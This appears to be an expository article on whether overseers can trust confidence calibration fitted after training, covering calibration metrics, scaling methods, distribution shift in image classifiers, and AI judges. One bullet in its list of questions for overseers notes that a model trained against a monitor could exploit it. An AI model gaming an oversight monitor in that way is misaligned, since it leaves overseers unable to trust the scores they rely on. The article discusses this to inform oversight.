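# Can an overseer trust calibration that was fitted after training?

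## What calibration is and how it is fitted after training

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecasts come true. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days to which it gave a 70% chance. The same test applies to an AI model that attaches a confidence to its answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if answers given with confidence p have probability p of being correct, for every p between 0 and 1.

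A model's overseer is the person, institution or program that uses the model's confidence to decide whether to accept, check or reject an output. Suppose a clinic accepts every scan reading that a model gives with 95% confidence and sends the others to a radiologist. If a quarter of the readings at 95% are wrong, the clinic accepts those errors and nobody checks them.

Developers can reward calibration during training, which produces learned calibration. They can instead leave the model unchanged and correct its reported confidence afterwards, which produces fitted, or post-hoc, calibration. Fitting is fast and takes little compute. It is often the only option for outsiders who can use a model only through a company's interface.

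Developers can choose which measure of a language model's confidence to correct. The probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text it produces can serve as its confidence. The model can also state its confidence in its answer, with a figure such as "80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the two are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

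### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but an overseer can't use its confidence to tell which answers are wrong. That requires ranking ability, which means the model tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

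$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

The Brier score does without groups. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A small example with ten answers shows how to compute the ECE and the Brier score. A model gives five answers 90% confidence, and four of them are right. It gives the other five 60% confidence, and only one is right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. For the Brier score, the squared error at 90% is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for the wrong one, which adds up to 0.85. At 60%, it is 0.16 for the right answer and 0.36 for each of the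 four wrong ones, which adds up to 1.60. Dividing the total of 2.45 by ten gives a Brier score of 0.245.

The AUROC measures ranking ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The five right and five wrong answers above form 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 1, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.8.

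The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. A forecaster who believes that an answer has chance q of being right, and reports p, expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper, and most fitting methods minimize it. Calibration error is not proper, and it also depends on how the answers are grouped.

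These measures can disagree sharply. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit, 87 remained. The average forecast was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine problems, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, whereas forecasting 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25 and forecasting 10.3% for every problem about 0.093. The forecasts were nearly worthless as probabilities, but their AUROC was 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The 0.714 is a loose estimate, because there were only nine successes and some of the problems shared a proof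 strategy. Still, the forecasts would help a mathematician decide where to start.

### Three ways to fit a correction

Fitted calibration is meant for confidence scores that rank answers usefully but are too high or too low. The common methods all start with a set of answers that the model did not train on and that have known outcomes. They fit a function that adjusts the raw confidence to better match those outcomes, then apply it to every new answer.

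Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A confidence of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, and 95% has about 3. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, the temperature. At a temperature of 2, log-odds of 3 become 1.5, which lowers the confidence from 95% to 82%. Temperatures above 1 pull every confidence towards 50%, and temperatures below 1 push it towards 0 or 100%. Fitting means finding the T that gives the lowest log loss on the known outcomes, which takes a fraction of a second. When a question has several options, the method divides each option's raw score by T before converting the scores to probabilities. This doesn't change which option scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

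Platt scaling fits two numbers. It multiplies the log-odds by a and then adds b:

$$\text{new log-odds} = a \times \text{old log-odds} + b$$

Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is 0 and a is 1/T. Without b, it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%, because dividing a positive number by a positive temperature never makes it negative. It can therefore lower 60% to 51% but never to 20%, the correct value for the lower group in the ten-answer example. The best temperature for that example is about 2.1, which leaves the lower group at 55%. Platt scaling with a near 1.55 and b near −2.01 changes 90% to 80% and 60% to 20%, which matches both groups exactly.

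Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It fits the step function that lies closest, in squared error, to the outcomes while never decreasing as confidence rises. The procedure sorts the answers by confidence and computes the success rate at each level. Wherever a level has a lower success rate than the one below it, the procedure merges the two and assigns both their combined success rate, repeating this until no such pair remains. In the conjecture forecasts, the success rates were 4.8% for forecasts in the fifties, 5.3% in the sixties, 17.6% in the seventies and 37.5% in the eighties, where the model settled three of eight problems. The single forecast of 90% failed. Because its 0% success rate is lower than the 37.5% in the band below, isotonic regression merges the top two bands and assigns all nine problems 33%.

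| Confidence reported | Upper five (4 right) | Lower five (1 right) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 90% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.8 |
| Best temperature | 74% | 55% | 0.21 | 0.222 | 0.8 |
| Platt or isotonic | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Always the base rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The zeros for Platt scaling and isotonic regression overstate how well they work, because both methods were fitted and scored on the same ten answers. On fresh data, a more flexible method can do worse than a simpler one. Guo and colleagues compared several methods on a 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 categories. The network's raw calibration error was 16.5%. Isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%, and a single temperature reduced it to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a generalization of Platt scaling that had about ten thousand numbers to fit here, raised the error to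 25.5% because it fitted chance patterns in the fitting data.

A single fitted number can also be too few to correct a model's confidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports corrections to the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On a task of rating the emotion in sentences, the raw calibration error was 0.624. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.351, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.005 and isotonic regression to 0.011. As in the ten-answer example, the confidence needed a downward shift, which temperature scaling cannot make.

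### What rescaling leaves unchanged

The AUROC column of the table is the same in every row except the last. A function is strictly increasing if a higher input always gives a higher output. Applying such a function to every confidence preserves the order of any two answers, and answers with equal confidence stay equal. AUROC depends only on how the confidences in each pair compare, so it cannot change. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state this as a proposition and conclude that a preserved ranking is compatible with either excellent or terrible calibration.

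Temperature scaling on log-odds qualifies, and so does Platt scaling as long as a is positive. Isotonic regression doesn't quite qualify, because its flat steps turn some differences into ties, as happened to the 90% forecast above. On multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling keeps the order of options within each question but can slightly change the order of answers across questions, because the result depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options. At a temperature of 2, an answer at 62% with two rivals at 19% each falls to 47%. An answer at 60% with a single rival at 40% falls only to 55%, so the second answer now ranks higher than the first.

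Rescaling corrects the confidence values but cannot separate two answers that the model scored alike. One of the five answers at 90% is wrong, and any function of the confidence gives it the same value as the other four. An overseer with time to check only the least confident half of the answers will check the same half before and after the fit. The fit does help an overseer who uses a fixed threshold. An overseer who accepts every answer above 50% would accept all ten at their raw confidence and get five wrong. After Platt scaling, the same rule accepts five answers, one of which is wrong.

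In the last row of the table, the model reports 50% every time. Half of the ten answers are right, so its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, which means its reports give no information about any particular answer. Its Brier score is 0.25, worse than the fitted report's 0.16. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows how to interpret such differences. The raw score minus the recalibrated score (0.245 − 0.16 = 0.085) measures miscalibration. The base-rate score minus the recalibrated score (0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09) measures how well the model tells answers apart. As *Probability calibration*, a guide for the software library scikit-learn, points out, a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration, since it can come from better discrimination.

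On the emotion-rating task, GPT-5-mini's Brier score after temperature scaling was 0.251, almost exactly the score from reporting 50% confidence for every answer. This suggests that temperature scaling had moved nearly every confidence to about 50%, in which case the calibration error of 0.351 implies that about 15% of the answers were right. Reporting 15% for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.127, close to the 0.130 measured after Platt scaling. If this reconstruction is right, Platt scaling reached its calibration error of 0.005 by doing little more than reporting the base rate. An overseer would have learned that the model was usually wrong on this task, but almost nothing about which answers were right.

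### Why language models need the repair

Language models are trained in two stages. Pretraining teaches a base model to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, largely by rewarding answers that people or programs prefer. Post-training tends to make calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the classic example. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the pretrained model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right, and the report found that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Developers have mostly stopped publishing this measurement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

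*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly convincing explanation of why base models start out well calibrated. Pretraining minimizes log loss, a proper scoring rule. If a model were right only 60% of the time on questions where it put 70% on its answer, lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss, and long training should already have made such an easy improvement. Training that maximizes a reward doesn't push a model toward calibration in this way. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered briefly, and many post-trained ones were overconfident. Within one family of Mistral models, the version trained to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but adding direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers over rejected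 ones, produced marked overconfidence. The reward itself may be part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the models that score answers during reward-based training give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

More recent measurements also show worse calibration after post-training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models. Calibration error rose from 0.018 to 0.262 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 0.042 to 0.400 for Qwen3-8B. Wrong answers at 95% confidence or more became 10 to 35 times as common. The post-trained models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate on these questions, which explains some of the gap but not most of it. The chat format does not fully explain the gap either. In three pairs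 prompted without it, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as their base versions.

Huang and colleagues also measured confidence by how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained models. The drop matters more for fitted calibration than the headline numbers do, because no rescaling can reverse it.

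Frontier models in 2026 are still often overconfident, though they vary a good deal. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six laboratories, which stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the Brier score for guessing at random and reporting 25% each time. But Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, and it shared the best score, 0.103, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Reasoning step by step can also produce underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this in base models on school mathematics, where the most frequent answer over many attempts was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of them. Post-training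 usually produces overconfidence, but an overseer should measure it before correcting for it.

Measuring calibration and fitting it both require labels, which are expensive where the overseer most needs help, such as in medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, avoid the need for labels by using the base model as the reference. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), runs the base and post-trained models on unlabelled questions and chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

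Fitting the temperature on every question goes wrong because, when the two models choose different answers, the base model's confidence is about its own answer, not the post-trained model's answer that needs a confidence estimate. Suppose the post-trained model picks one of four options, and the base model gives that option only 10%. No temperature can bring the post-trained model's top option below 25%, so fitting to this question pushes the temperature up without limit, and the same temperature has to be used for all questions. DACA therefore uses only the questions on which the models agree.

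It cut the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, averaged over the subjects of MMLU. Ordinary temperature scaling with labels reached 9.7%, but it was fitted only on MMLU's small validation sets, and more labels would probably have closed the gap. The reference model can come from a different company. Using Google's Gemma-3-12B base model as the reference cut the error of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. *DiCal* (2026), a later method for post-trained models, also builds on disagreement.

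DACA has two weaknesses. It learns a temperature from questions on which the base and post-trained models agree, then also applies it to questions on which they disagree, where it has no evidence that the temperature is right. It also relies on the base model's calibration, so it can be no better than that calibration is on the questions at hand. The base model's calibration may be poor on mathematical reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 in every base model it examined, and that reinforcement learning on checkable answers made the overconfidence worse.

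### Other routes, and three questions for all of them

Several methods besides rescaling can produce better confidence estimates from a finished model. A wrapper is a procedure applied around the model. Conformal prediction, for example, replaces a single answer with a set of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Aggregation combines several answers or forecasts into one, usually by averaging. Learned calibration trains the model further to change its own reports. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that further supervised training restored calibrated confidence in a small Qwen model after reinforcement learning had damaged it. A probe is a small classifier trained to estimate a quantity, such as the chance of being right, from the model's internal activity.

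An overseer who means to rely on any of these has three things to find out.

- **Does the calibration survive a change of data?** Guo and colleagues assumed that the fitting data and the later data come from the same distribution. A difference between the two is a distribution shift, and nothing in the fitting procedure guards against it. The surest remedy is to refit on target labels, meaning known outcomes from the setting in which the overseer will use the confidence, but those may be scarce or may arrive too late.
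- **Can a model exploit it?** Training may reward a model for outputs that a monitor scores highly. A strictly increasing correction leaves the monitor's ordering as it was, so a bad output that the monitor ranked above a good one still ranks above it, however honest the numbers have become on average.
- **Does it hide something an auditor should see?** A constant report of the base rate passes a calibration test perfectly. So might a correction that makes the average come out right while the confidence on some particular group of cases is badly wrong.

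## Image classifiers recalibrated on clean pictures and tested on degraded ones

The longest-running test of fitted calibration under distribution shift uses image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a category from a fixed list. Researchers fit a correction on ordinary photographs, then blur or otherwise damage other photographs whose categories they know, and measure the calibration error again. Many researchers use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

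A single temperature works very well when the test data match the data it was fitted on. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of one ImageNet network from 6.3% to 2.0% and of another from 5.5% to 1.9%. They also fitted a separate multiplier for each category, and the multipliers came out nearly identical, so a single number seemed to capture most of the error in these networks' confidence.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted a temperature on clean pictures and tested it on pictures degraded by 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities. Across the degraded versions of ImageNet, the median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.102 without the fitted temperature and 0.072 with it. The temperature removed less than a third of the error, compared with about two thirds in the clean test two years earlier. On the worst quarter of the degraded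 versions, the ECE with the fitted temperature was 0.129 or more.

Ensembles held up better. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities, which gave a median ECE of 0.032. Five networks gave most of the gain, and doubling the width of a single network did not reproduce it. This is probably because separately trained networks make different mistakes on a damaged picture. If one puts 90% on "cat" and another puts 90% on "dog", their average puts at most 50% on either, so an ensemble can become less confident when a picture is hard to read.

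The temperature did not always help. It raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 on a network that predicted clicks on online advertisements, when the network was tested with some of its input features scrambled. In that test, the ensemble had a better Brier score than the raw network but no better ECE.

### Why a fixed correction stops working

A fitted map converts one confidence value into another without using the picture. Suppose that on clean pictures a network gives 90% confidence to a group of answers, and 80% of them are right. A temperature of about 1.6 lowers the confidence to 80%, which matches the accuracy. Suppose also that on blurred pictures, only 50% of the answers with a raw confidence of 90% are right. The map still returns 80%, which is 30 points too high but better than the raw confidence, which is 40 points too high.

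Now suppose the network starts out underconfident, with 70% confidence in a group of answers that are right 80% of the time. A temperature of about 0.6 raises its confidence to 80%. When accuracy falls to 50%, the fitted confidence is again 30 points too high, but the raw confidence would have been only 20 points too high.

| Share of answers right | Gap at raw 90% | Gap after lowering to 80% | Gap at raw 70% | Gap after raising to 80% |
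|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (clean) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 75% | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

For the underconfident network, the fit stops helping once accuracy falls below 75%, which is halfway between the raw and fitted confidence. When accuracy is between 70% and 75%, the raw confidence is still too low, but it is closer to the accuracy than the fitted confidence is.

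All of this assumes that accuracy at a given confidence falls, which it need not. If the network lowered its confidence on blurred pictures by the right amount, the answers it gave with 90% confidence would still be right 80% of the time, and the map from 90% to 80% would stay correct. Networks do lower their confidence on damaged pictures, but not enough.

Classifiers lower their confidence even less when a picture looks normal but shows something new. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to sort pictures into 25 broad categories, such as dogs and fungi, then tested them on kinds of dog and fungus that were missing from the training pictures. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 91% to 61%, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Its ECE rose from 2.5% to 21.7%. Corruptions that reduced accuracy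 by the same amount lowered its confidence by about 19 points, compared with 11 for the unfamiliar kinds.

The corrections that Su and colleagues fitted on the familiar kinds reduced the difference in calibration but did not eliminate it. Ranking also got worse, with AUROC falling by 0.15 to 0.18 on most of their datasets, and no rescaling can fix that. An overseer who distrusts a classifier only when the pictures look bad would miss this kind of shift.

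### Newer networks that start out underconfident

The early results came from networks that were overconfident on clean pictures. In 2021, however, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest classifiers were among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then compared three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). They fitted four kinds of correction on a tenth of ImageNet's validation pictures and tested them on the remaining clean pictures, on corrupted versions (19 types of corruption, each at five severities), and on two collections of new photographs.

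On clean pictures, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, because their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. Fitting one temperature reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, a far larger improvement for ConvNeXt.

Corruption reversed the benefit of recalibration for some of the newer networks. As corruption grew more severe, the newer networks' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, which offset their initial underconfidence and lowered their uncorrected ECE. A temperature fitted to an underconfident network is below 1, so it raises confidence and removes the underconfidence that would have offset the fall in accuracy. Temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth severity and by 0.034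 at the fifth. The other three corrections also made EVA's calibration worse at both severities.

The results were similar on the new photographs, which had no artificial damage. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure and is only a mild shift, but fitting already made EVA's calibration worse on it. Fitting still improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2, but worsened it on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong. Raising ConvNeXt's confidence did harm even though its raw confidence tended to stay too low under severe shifts. The 75% row of the table suggests that the fit overshoots as soon as less than half of the original underconfidence remains.

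After fitting, the newer networks still had lower calibration error under severe shift than the older ones. But this advantage may not carry over to specialist pictures. When Hekler and colleagues retrained several of the networks on pictures of skin lesions and corrupted those pictures, calibration error rose along with classification error for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the difference to the vast numbers of similar pictures used to train ImageNet networks, which medical networks usually lack.

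### Satellite pictures under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a similar test in a setting where degraded pictures are routine. They trained a linear classifier on the features from each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numerical features. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial pictures, seven from everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers fitted a temperature on 400 clean pictures per dataset, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

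On clean pictures, the satellite-trained encoders had an average ECE of 0.034. At the middle severity of cloud, it was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. For the encoders trained on everyday photographs, the figures were 0.241 and 0.251. Accuracy across all 16 encoders had fallen from 84% to 34%, and almost all of them were overconfident. Temperature scaling had so little effect under cloud because the encoders had needed only a small adjustment on the clean pictures used to fit it.

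Temperature scaling had larger effects on some individual encoders than the averages show, in both directions. Two encoders, Prithvi and Swin-Tiny, had almost the same ECE on clean pictures, 0.062 and 0.064. Under cloud, temperature scaling lowered Prithvi's ECE by 0.066, from about 0.59, and raised Swin-Tiny's by 0.069, from about 0.09. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the two encoders looked alike before the shift. Their opposite responses would follow from the table if Prithvi was overconfident on clean pictures and Swin-Tiny was underconfident.

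An overseer can check for this by looking at the fitted temperature. If a shift is likely to cause overconfidence, a temperature below 1 deserves more suspicion than one above 1.

Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean pictures would not have helped either. The ranking of the 16 encoders by clean ECE was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no association). An overseer also could not rely on passing the least confident tenth of the answers to a person. The accuracy this gained shrank towards zero as the cloud thickened, because many wrong answers were confident.

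### What the other remedies achieved

Ensembles improved calibration much less on the satellite pictures than on ImageNet. Lehmann and colleagues trained five linear classifiers on each encoder and averaged their probabilities. When their per-encoder results are averaged within each group, the ensembles reduced ECE at the middle severity of cloud by about 0.04, to about 0.36, for the satellite-trained group and by less than 0.01 for the group trained on everyday photographs. Under the heaviest cloud, the ensemble raised Prithvi's error. The five classifiers used the same features from the same encoder, so their predictions probably could not differ nearly as much as those of ten separately trained networks.

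The researchers also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents uncertainty over many possible classifiers. The change roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean pictures, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a similar trade-off on real shifts, such as a change of scanner in mammography. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. For single models, the best remedy was to add unrelated pictures of surface textures to the fitting set, equal to about a tenth of its size. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for distribution shift. A network can't be right about a picture that belongs to none of its categories, so fitting on the textures presumably lowers its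 confidence on all pictures. That would also explain why calibration on unshifted pictures often got worse.

Ensembles again improved calibration on both matching and shifted pictures, here with only three models each. Roschewitz and colleagues found that fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while fitting one to the average gave better calibration on matching pictures. A plausible reason is that averaging calibrated members already makes the ensemble somewhat underconfident on clean pictures, and a temperature fitted afterwards removes that underconfidence, as it did for EVA. The texture pictures, which were so useful for single models, often made ensembles worse.

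An overseer who has no labels for the new pictures can still use them to choose the temperature. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes matching a large image-and-text model's probabilities to those of a second model, much as DACA does for language models. Unlike a temperature fitted in advance, one chosen this way adapts to the shift. But the second model typically becomes somewhat overconfident under shift, and the fit will reproduce some of that overconfidence.

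### When the people labelling the pictures disagree

All these tests assume that each picture has one correct category. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, drops that assumption, using 10,000 small pictures, each labelled by about 51 people. If 30 of them call a blurry animal a cat and 21 call it a dog, the usual fitting procedure records only "cat". A network that reports 95% for "cat" counts as right, and reporting 99% would improve its log loss, even though only 59% of the labellers chose "cat".

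Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full spread of human answers, then scored both against the spread of answers on held-out pictures. The single-label temperature was too low for all three networks tested, and the other was 1.26 to 1.32 times as high. Using the single-label temperature worsened the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003, because people seldom disagree about these pictures.

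The gap was much larger on a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where Dogah used examples with 100 human judgments each. The single-label temperature's Brier score was worse by 0.079 on average. Disagreement among the labellers explains only part of this. Dogah fitted the single-label temperature on a separate validation set but fitted its rival on half of the ambiguous test examples, so the rival also had the advantage of data that matched the test. For one small model, DistilBERT, switching to the rival temperature cut the ECE from 0.241 to 0.041 on one set of examples. If that error was measured against the majority label, as it was for the pictures, much of the improvement came from correcting an ordinary distribution shift.

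## AI judges recalibrated on one task and used on another

A judge is a language model that scores another model's output. An overseer can treat the score as a confidence, accepting answers above some threshold and sending the rest to a person. Correcting an overconfident judge requires known outcomes, which are easiest to get on tasks that a program can mark. An overseer might therefore fit the correction on mathematics problems, for example, and then use it on summaries. This is a bigger change than going from clean pictures to cloudy ones, because the task itself changes.

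### 1,176 transfers between tasks

Afrin and Shihab measured how often a transferred correction helps, using eight tasks: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, finding an answer in a passage, two kinds of yes/no question, summarization, Python programming, and questions that invite common misconceptions. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 questions from each task. They graded the answers by fixed rules, such as running the official tests on programs.

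Afrin and Shihab gave each judge the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and asked it for a single number between 0.0 and 1.0 for how correct the model's answer was. They used that number as the judge's confidence. When a reply contained no number, they substituted 0.5. This happened in 21% of one judge's replies, but leaving out the substituted scores did not change their conclusions. The wording of the instruction is a weakness, because a judge can follow it by giving 0.7 to a partly correct answer without meaning that the answer has a 70% chance of being right.

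The researchers split each task's questions into groups of 24 and 16. To test a transfer from mathematics to programming, for example, they fitted the correction on the 24 mathematics questions and tested it on the 24 programming questions. They fitted a second correction on labels from the other 16 programming questions, to compare with the transferred one. Testing eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters on each of 56 ordered pairs of tasks gave 448 transfers. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. The first eight judges then scored answers from a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which added another 448.

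In the main 448 transfers, the raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 from reporting 50% every time. A temperature fitted on the old task lowered the average to 0.267 but made the score worse in 13% of transfers. Platt scaling fitted on the old task lowered the average only to 0.362 and made the score worse in 34% of transfers, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.336 and made the score worse in 33%. One temperature fitted on the seven other tasks pooled together lowered the average to 0.251 and made the score worse in 17%. A temperature fitted on the 16 target labels lowered it to 0.243 and made the score worse in 9%, while Platt scaling fitted on the same labels lowered it to 0.278 and made the score worse in 12%.

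Even the best of these methods did only slightly better than always predicting 50%. The judges' scores ranked answers poorly (an average AUROC of 0.61), so most of the improvement came from removing extreme confidence.

Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its intercept reflects the old task's success rate. In a fifth of the fits on an old task, the slope fell almost to zero, so the corrected judge reported nearly the same confidence for every answer. If that confidence is 80%, the success rate on the old task, and only 30% of answers on the new task are right, the Brier score is 0.46. A temperature that is far too high does less damage because it moves confidence toward 50%, which gives a Brier score near 0.25.

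The paper's abstract compares 9% for a temperature fitted on target labels with 34% for transferred Platt scaling, so both the labels and the method differ. The closer comparison is between the temperature fitted on target labels, at 9% (95% interval 0 to 24%), and the transferred temperature, at 13% (2 to 26%), and these intervals overlap almost completely. The temperature fitted on target labels also had the lower figure on the second model's answers, 5% against 8%, and the best or equal best average across ten random splits. Sixteen target labels probably help, but for fitting a single temperature their benefit over labels from the old task looks small.

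The individual results are noisy, because a correction can look harmful by chance in a test on 24 answers. The 448 transfers also reuse the same 64 combinations of judge and task, so they provide less independent evidence than 448 separate tests would. For two of the tasks, the labels of right and wrong are approximate. In summarization, overlap with a reference text determined the label in clear cases, and a small language model labeled the other 65%.

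### Better judges had more to lose

The larger judges gave better raw scores, and transferred Platt scaling made them worse on average. Adding the average changes that Afrin and Shihab report to the raw Brier scores gives these figures:

| Judges | Raw | Platt from old task | Platt from 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with 1–7 billion parameters | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| Four with 7–9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
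| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

The transferred map made the four larger judges worse in 55% of transfers. Platt scaling fitted with target labels never made Sonnet 4.5 worse. One frontier judge and 56 transfers can't establish a trend, and Sonnet 4.5 is no longer near the frontier. But the pattern makes sense, because almost any correction that makes a poor judge less extreme will improve it, while a good judge has less error to remove and the correction can still shift it toward the wrong success rate.

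Afrin and Shihab also measured how recalibration affected decisions to accept an answer or abstain. Their rule accepted an answer if its confidence was at least 50% and gave a penalty of 0.5 for each abstention. For every judge and task, they fitted a Platt map on the other seven tasks. Recalibration raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728 and reduced the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37%. Abstaining every time would have given an average penalty of 0.5, lower than using the judge with or without recalibration.

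The paper attributes the rise to scores that fell below the threshold, but the extra abstentions explain only part of it. Abstentions, counted at 0.5 each, contributed 0.13 to the cost before the correction and 0.315 after it. Mistakes among accepted answers contributed the rest, about 0.38 before and 0.41 after, so their contribution rose slightly even though the judges accepted half as many answers. One possible reason is that the average success rate on the other seven tasks is higher when the left-out task is harder. A map fitted on those seven would then tend to accept answers on hard tasks and abstain on easy ones. Temperature scaling would have left the cost at 0.507, since it can't move a confidence across 50%.

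### Corrections to a model's confidence in its own answers

Corrections also transfer unreliably when no judge is involved. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) corrected the probabilities that models gave to their own answers to mathematics problems in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. For Llama-3.1-8B, an isotonic map fitted on easy problems lowered the calibration error on hard ones by 0.209, but a map fitted on hard problems raised the error on easy ones by 0.189. The map from easy problems corrects too little for hard ones but still helps, as with overconfident image classifiers, while the map from hard problems lowers confidence far too much for easy ones.

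Applying one model's correction to another model can be worse. A temperature fitted for Qwen3-4B on the easy problems raised Llama's calibration error on the same problems by 0.658, to about 0.82. Llama got 82% of these problems right, so its corrected confidence must have been close to zero on nearly every answer.

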